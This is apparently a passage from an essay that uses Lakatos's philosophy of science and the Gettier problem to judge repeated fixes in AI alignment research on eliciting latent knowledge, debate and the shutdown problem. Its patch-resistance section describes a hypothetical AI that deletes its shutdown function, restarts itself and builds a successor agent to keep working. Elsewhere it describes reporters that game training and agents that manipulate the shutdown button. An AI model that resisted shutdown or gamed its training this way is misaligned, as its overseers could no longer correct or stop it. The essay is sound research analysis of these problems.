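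In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) describes several possible responses. In *monster-barring*, a mathematician denies that the hollow cube is a polyhedron. In *exception-barring*, the mathematician accepts it as a polyhedron but restricts the conjecture to solids without cavities. In *lemma-incorporation*, the mathematician finds the step of the proof that fails for the hollow cube and makes that step a condition of the theorem. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube because its surface is in two separate pieces. The new theorem therefore covers only solids that can be flattened in this way.

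Any restriction may exclude too much. A cube with a square tunnel through it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so a theorem that excludes all solids with tunnels leaves out a case where the formula works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points to a worse danger: the theorem may end up covering only the solids for which the formula is true, which would make it impossible to refute but useless.

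Alignment researchers respond to counterexamples in similar ways. Someone who dismisses ARC's test cases as too strange to matter is barring monsters. Dismissing a case is reasonable if there is an argument for doing so, as there was for the AI that simulates every atom. The promise not to use bombs that Taylor considered for the causal version of utility indifference would have been an exception. The stability condition in debate is closest to lemma-incorporation, because it comes from looking at why obfuscated arguments work.

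A restriction is useful if people can check whether a case meets it without running the method to see whether it fails. In the 2026 debate protocol, Bob can calculate how fragile an argument is from its structure. A claim that a reporter will be honest "unless its predictor makes simulation easier than translation" is much less useful, because nobody knows how to check that condition for a real predictor.

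Lakatos also discussed counterexamples that refute a theorem without breaking any stated step of its proof, which means the proof depends on a hidden premise. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues challenges ARC's diagnosis of ELK in a similar way, because it doesn't need an ontology mismatch. It reveals another premise, that training favours honesty over a dishonest alternative that scores equally well.

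### Sixty years of repairing a definition

Philosophy also has a long record of failed fixes. Many philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In one, Smith shows you a new Ford and the bill of sale. You conclude that either Smith owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although you have no idea where Brown is. Smith is lying about the car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Your belief is justified and true, but you don't seem to know it.

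Philosophers added conditions to the definition of knowledge, and other philosophers found counterexamples to the new versions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, no definition has won wide acceptance.

Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argues that this was bound to happen. Most of the definitions require a true belief that also meets some further condition, such as having good evidence, that makes truth likely but doesn't guarantee it. To construct a counterexample to any definition of this kind, she starts with a belief that meets the further condition but is false through bad luck, then changes an unrelated detail so that the belief is true through good luck.

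For example, a doctor concludes from a patient's symptoms and antibodies that the patient has virus X. In fact, an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection. The doctor's belief is well justified but false. Now suppose the patient also caught virus X very recently, too late to affect the symptoms or the blood test. The belief is now true, but only by luck.

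Zagzebski's recipe is stronger evidence than another counterexample would be, because it also works on definitions nobody has proposed yet. It also identifies the premise a philosopher has to give up, which is that justification is closely connected to truth but doesn't guarantee it. In the shutdown problem, the proof about bets is the same kind of evidence against utility indifference. ARC has only part of a recipe against penalties on reporters, because it hasn't shown that there is always a reporter that games the penalty and is easy enough to compute.

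In *What Good are Counterexamples?*, Weatherson (2003) suggests that knowledge might be justified true belief after all. People once thought that whales were fish, and changed their minds because another classification was better. Weatherson thinks a theory should fit most of our intuitions, but should also be simple, avoid unacceptable consequences and pick out an important category. Justified true belief does badly on Gettier's cases but may do well enough on the other tests to be worth keeping. Many philosophers also give less weight to counterexamples that are obscure or fantastic.

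Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, replies that a defender of the old definition would need to identify the mental shortcut that misleads people about Gettier's cases, show independently that they use it, show that it produces their verdicts, and explain why the word "know" still refers to justified true belief. Williamson knows of no promising attempt to do this.

He also criticizes the philosophers who kept adding conditions. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every point on a graph, including wrongly measured ones, but it will probably miss the next point. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. A training loss with a separate penalty for every bad reporter ARC has described could overfit in the same way. Some of those reporters may be impossible, which would make them comparable to wrongly measured points. If one simple penalty handled all but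 one case, it would be worth asking whether that case could really occur.

Weatherson's defence is weaker for a safety method than for a definition. A definition can be useful even if it gives the wrong answer about a bizarre case, but the same mistake may make a safety method fail, because a capable AI might have a reason to *create* that case. His point that a counterexample can rest on a mistaken judgment still applies to ELK, where people have to judge which stories are plausible. Williamson's demands suggest that critics of a story should explain what would stop it from happening.

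Weatherson ends with a suggestion from Peter Klein about why Gettier's cases matter. They may show that justified true belief combines two unrelated things, beliefs whose justification is connected to their truth and beliefs that are justified and true by coincidence. The three alignment counterexamples do something similar:

- A perfect training score can come from a direct translator or a human simulator.
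- An argument that nobody has refuted may be sound or obfuscated.
- A good expected result if nobody presses the button may come from good work, or from arranging a press whenever things go badly.

In all three cases, the designers relied on something that usually accompanies what they wanted. A fix that doesn't separate the good cases from the bad ones is likely to fail on another version of the same counterexample.

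### Patch resistance

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *patch resistance* for difficulties that tend to reappear in another form after a simple repair. Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives an example with a shutdown button. Programmers write a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more by staying on. They take away a million points if the AI deletes or disables the function, so it writes another function that restarts it after each shutdown. When they penalise that too, it builds a separate agent to continue its work while it is off.

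The failures resemble each other because the AI chooses the available action that scores highest. When that action is banned, the best one left is likely to be very similar. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* calls this the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

Arbital's second source of patch resistance is that what people want may be too complicated for a simple rule. An AI that tries to produce smiles might pin people's lips into place. If the programmers tell it to produce the brain states behind smiles, it might give people heroin. If they then rule out artificial drugs, it might alter people's genes so that their bodies make something similar.

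A patch-resistant problem can still have a solution. Early AI researchers tried to write logical rules for everyday reasoning, such as the rule that a burglar alarm suggests a burglar unless there has just been an earthquake. They kept having to add special cases until causal models gave them a compact way to represent such reasoning. An entry on LessWrong therefore treats patch resistance as relative to the current state of the art.

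Patch resistance is hard to distinguish from ordinary slow progress because both can produce a long run of failures. A commenter on Arbital's page wrote that, with hard theoretical problems, every promising approach often has at least one step that doesn't work at first, but the rest is often easy once someone understands why.

One test would be to ask critics, before they see the details of the next fix, to predict how it will fail. If they are usually right, and the fixes usually fail for the same reason, the problem is probably patch-resistant. If the failures are unrelated, researchers are more likely to be working through a list of separate problems. Barnes and Christiano's early changes to debate look more like the second case, because evasive answers, shifting meanings and bad scoring rules each needed a different repair. The test is also fair to supporters, because critics have to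 risk being wrong.

It would also help to check whether separate repairs turn into one simpler idea, as happened with causal models. Repairs to utility indifference have not combined in this way. The causal version replaced one failure with bad bets that no formula of this kind can avoid completely, which makes utility indifference the clearest case of patch resistance among the three. The evidence from ELK is mixed, since the human simulator predictably survives improvements to the labels, but many of the counterexamples to penalties needed new assumptions of their own.

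### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos later developed a way to judge a whole series of repairs. He described science as a competition between *research programmes*, each with a *hard core* of central claims and a *protective belt* of other assumptions that scientists change when a prediction fails. The hard core is much like the core assumption of an alignment approach.

A programme is *progressive* if its new theories predict things that earlier theories and rival programmes don't, and some of these predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if its new theories predict nothing new or their new predictions fail. Proposing Neptune to explain Uranus's orbit was progressive because astronomers could look for the new planet, and they found it. Adding a special rule to Newton's theory that applied only to Uranus would have accounted for the orbit but predicted nothing new.

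Most fixes in alignment theory don't predict any observations, but Lakatos's work suggests two ways to judge them. One comes from his co-author Elie Zahar. Astronomers had known about Mercury's strange orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, but Zahar counted the explanation as a new success because Einstein hadn't designed his theory to explain the orbit. By the same reasoning, an alignment fix deserves extra credit if it handles a counterexample it wasn't designed for. The causal version of utility indifference deserves some extra credit. It was designed to stop the agent from exploiting the asteroid, but it also gives the agent a reason to build machines that obey the button.

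The other comes from Lakatos's criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. Carnap's attempts led to smaller problems, and solving those led to still smaller ones, until he was writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a *degenerating problem-shift*. He didn't object to changing the problem if the new one was more interesting, but he thought Carnap was mostly solving problems that Carnap's own project had created.

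### The same questions for all three cases

The table applies four questions to the main fixes. The shutdown problem has two rows because one fix uses agents that maximise expected utility and the other does not.

| Fix | Handles the old cases? | Keeps the original claim? | Names the premise it gives up? | Risks a new test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK: explain the network instead of training a reporter | Not yet | No | Partly | Yes, due by August 2027 |
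| Debate: reward only stable arguments | False arguments, yes; fragile honest ones, no | For some questions | Yes | Yes, but with little evidence so far |
| Shutdown: causal utility indifference | Yes | Partly | Only afterwards | Yes, and it failed |
| Shutdown: no preference about when to shut down | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, with partial success |

ARC's plan for ELK avoids the human simulator in theory, but ARC can't yet use an explanation to tell a real diamond from a fake. The plan also no longer claims that some practical training strategy will produce a direct translator. ARC has stated what it now assumes about explanations but hasn't shown which of its earlier assumptions was false, so it has only partly identified the premise it gave up. Trying to explain tiny networks is a real test because ARC could clearly fail, but it mainly tests ARC's theory of explanation. A critic could compare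 ARC's work on random networks to Carnap's coloured balls, but that would be unfair if the work leads to explanations of trained networks, which would be valuable even without a solution to ELK.

The new debate protocols stop obfuscated arguments from winning, but as Barnes pointed out, they don't help the long honest arguments in the original physics debates. They therefore keep debate's promise only for questions with stable arguments. The claim that debaters can always find the flaw in a false argument is explicitly given up. Stability has also been useful beyond its original purpose, because it covers computations that Chen and colleagues can check with only one prover. To test stability on real questions, researchers could ask experts for honest arguments on hard questions with known answers, then count how many sub-claims would have to be false to overturn each argument. If one or two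 were usually enough, the protocols would be of little use for hard questions.

**Causal indifference** handles both the coin and the machines that ignore the button. It still combines two utility functions, but it drops the claim that the agent's normal work will be unaffected. At first the drawback was only a suspicion, recorded on Arbital's page, that the agent might misbehave because it gives almost no weight to the real world. Taylor then worked out what this would mean. The fix came with a new claim about how the agent would behave, and that claim turned out to be false.

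**No preference about timing.** Thornley's design doesn't reliably prevent the coin trick or require obedient machines. It also gives up the assumption that the agent has complete preferences, so it isn't a repair of utility indifference. But Thornley says so openly, and the design has passed part of a test. What Cullen and colleagues taught their language models largely carried over to a new kind of gamble. Of the four fixes, this one comes closest to what Lakatos meant by a successful new prediction.

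The two rows with a "no" in the third column show that a fix can be progress for the field and still count against the approach it came from. Thornley's agents, for example, could work without making utility indifference any more credible. The success of a replacement is usually not a defence of the original idea, though supporters sometimes treat it as one.

### Can anyone tell in time?

The strongest objection to Lakatos's standard is that degenerating programmes can recover. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but nobody detected the shift until 1838. Astronomers would have made a serious mistake by abandoning the theory over this one failed prediction.

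Lakatos backed a verdict that later looked wrong. In 1974 his colleague Peter Urbach, working closely with him, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large rises in IQ scores from one generation to the next, which heredity couldn't explain.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend turned this into a dilemma. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will lose some that would have recovered, but if they may continue, it is hard to see what the standard is for. Lakatos replied that his standard was for judging programmes and didn't tell scientists what to work on, though supporters of a degenerating programme should admit its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Lakatos still describes the dilemma as an open problem.

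Feyerabend's objection is convincing as advice to researchers, but much less so for a developer who has to decide whether to rely on a method this year, because a recovery in thirteen years would come too late. Lakatos and Feyerabend both thought a programme's success depends largely on the talent and resources of its supporters. Few people have worked on any of these three problems, so a fix may look degenerating only because it lacked researchers.

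Even without hindsight, we can ask whether an approach's supporters know what result would resolve the counterexample. The followers of Copernicus did, because they could say which stars should appear to move and roughly when. ARC does too, at least for its work on explanations, and so do researchers who expect most important questions to have stable arguments. A supporter of utility indifference who still hopes for a formula with no bad bets is in a worse position, because the proof rules out such a formula.
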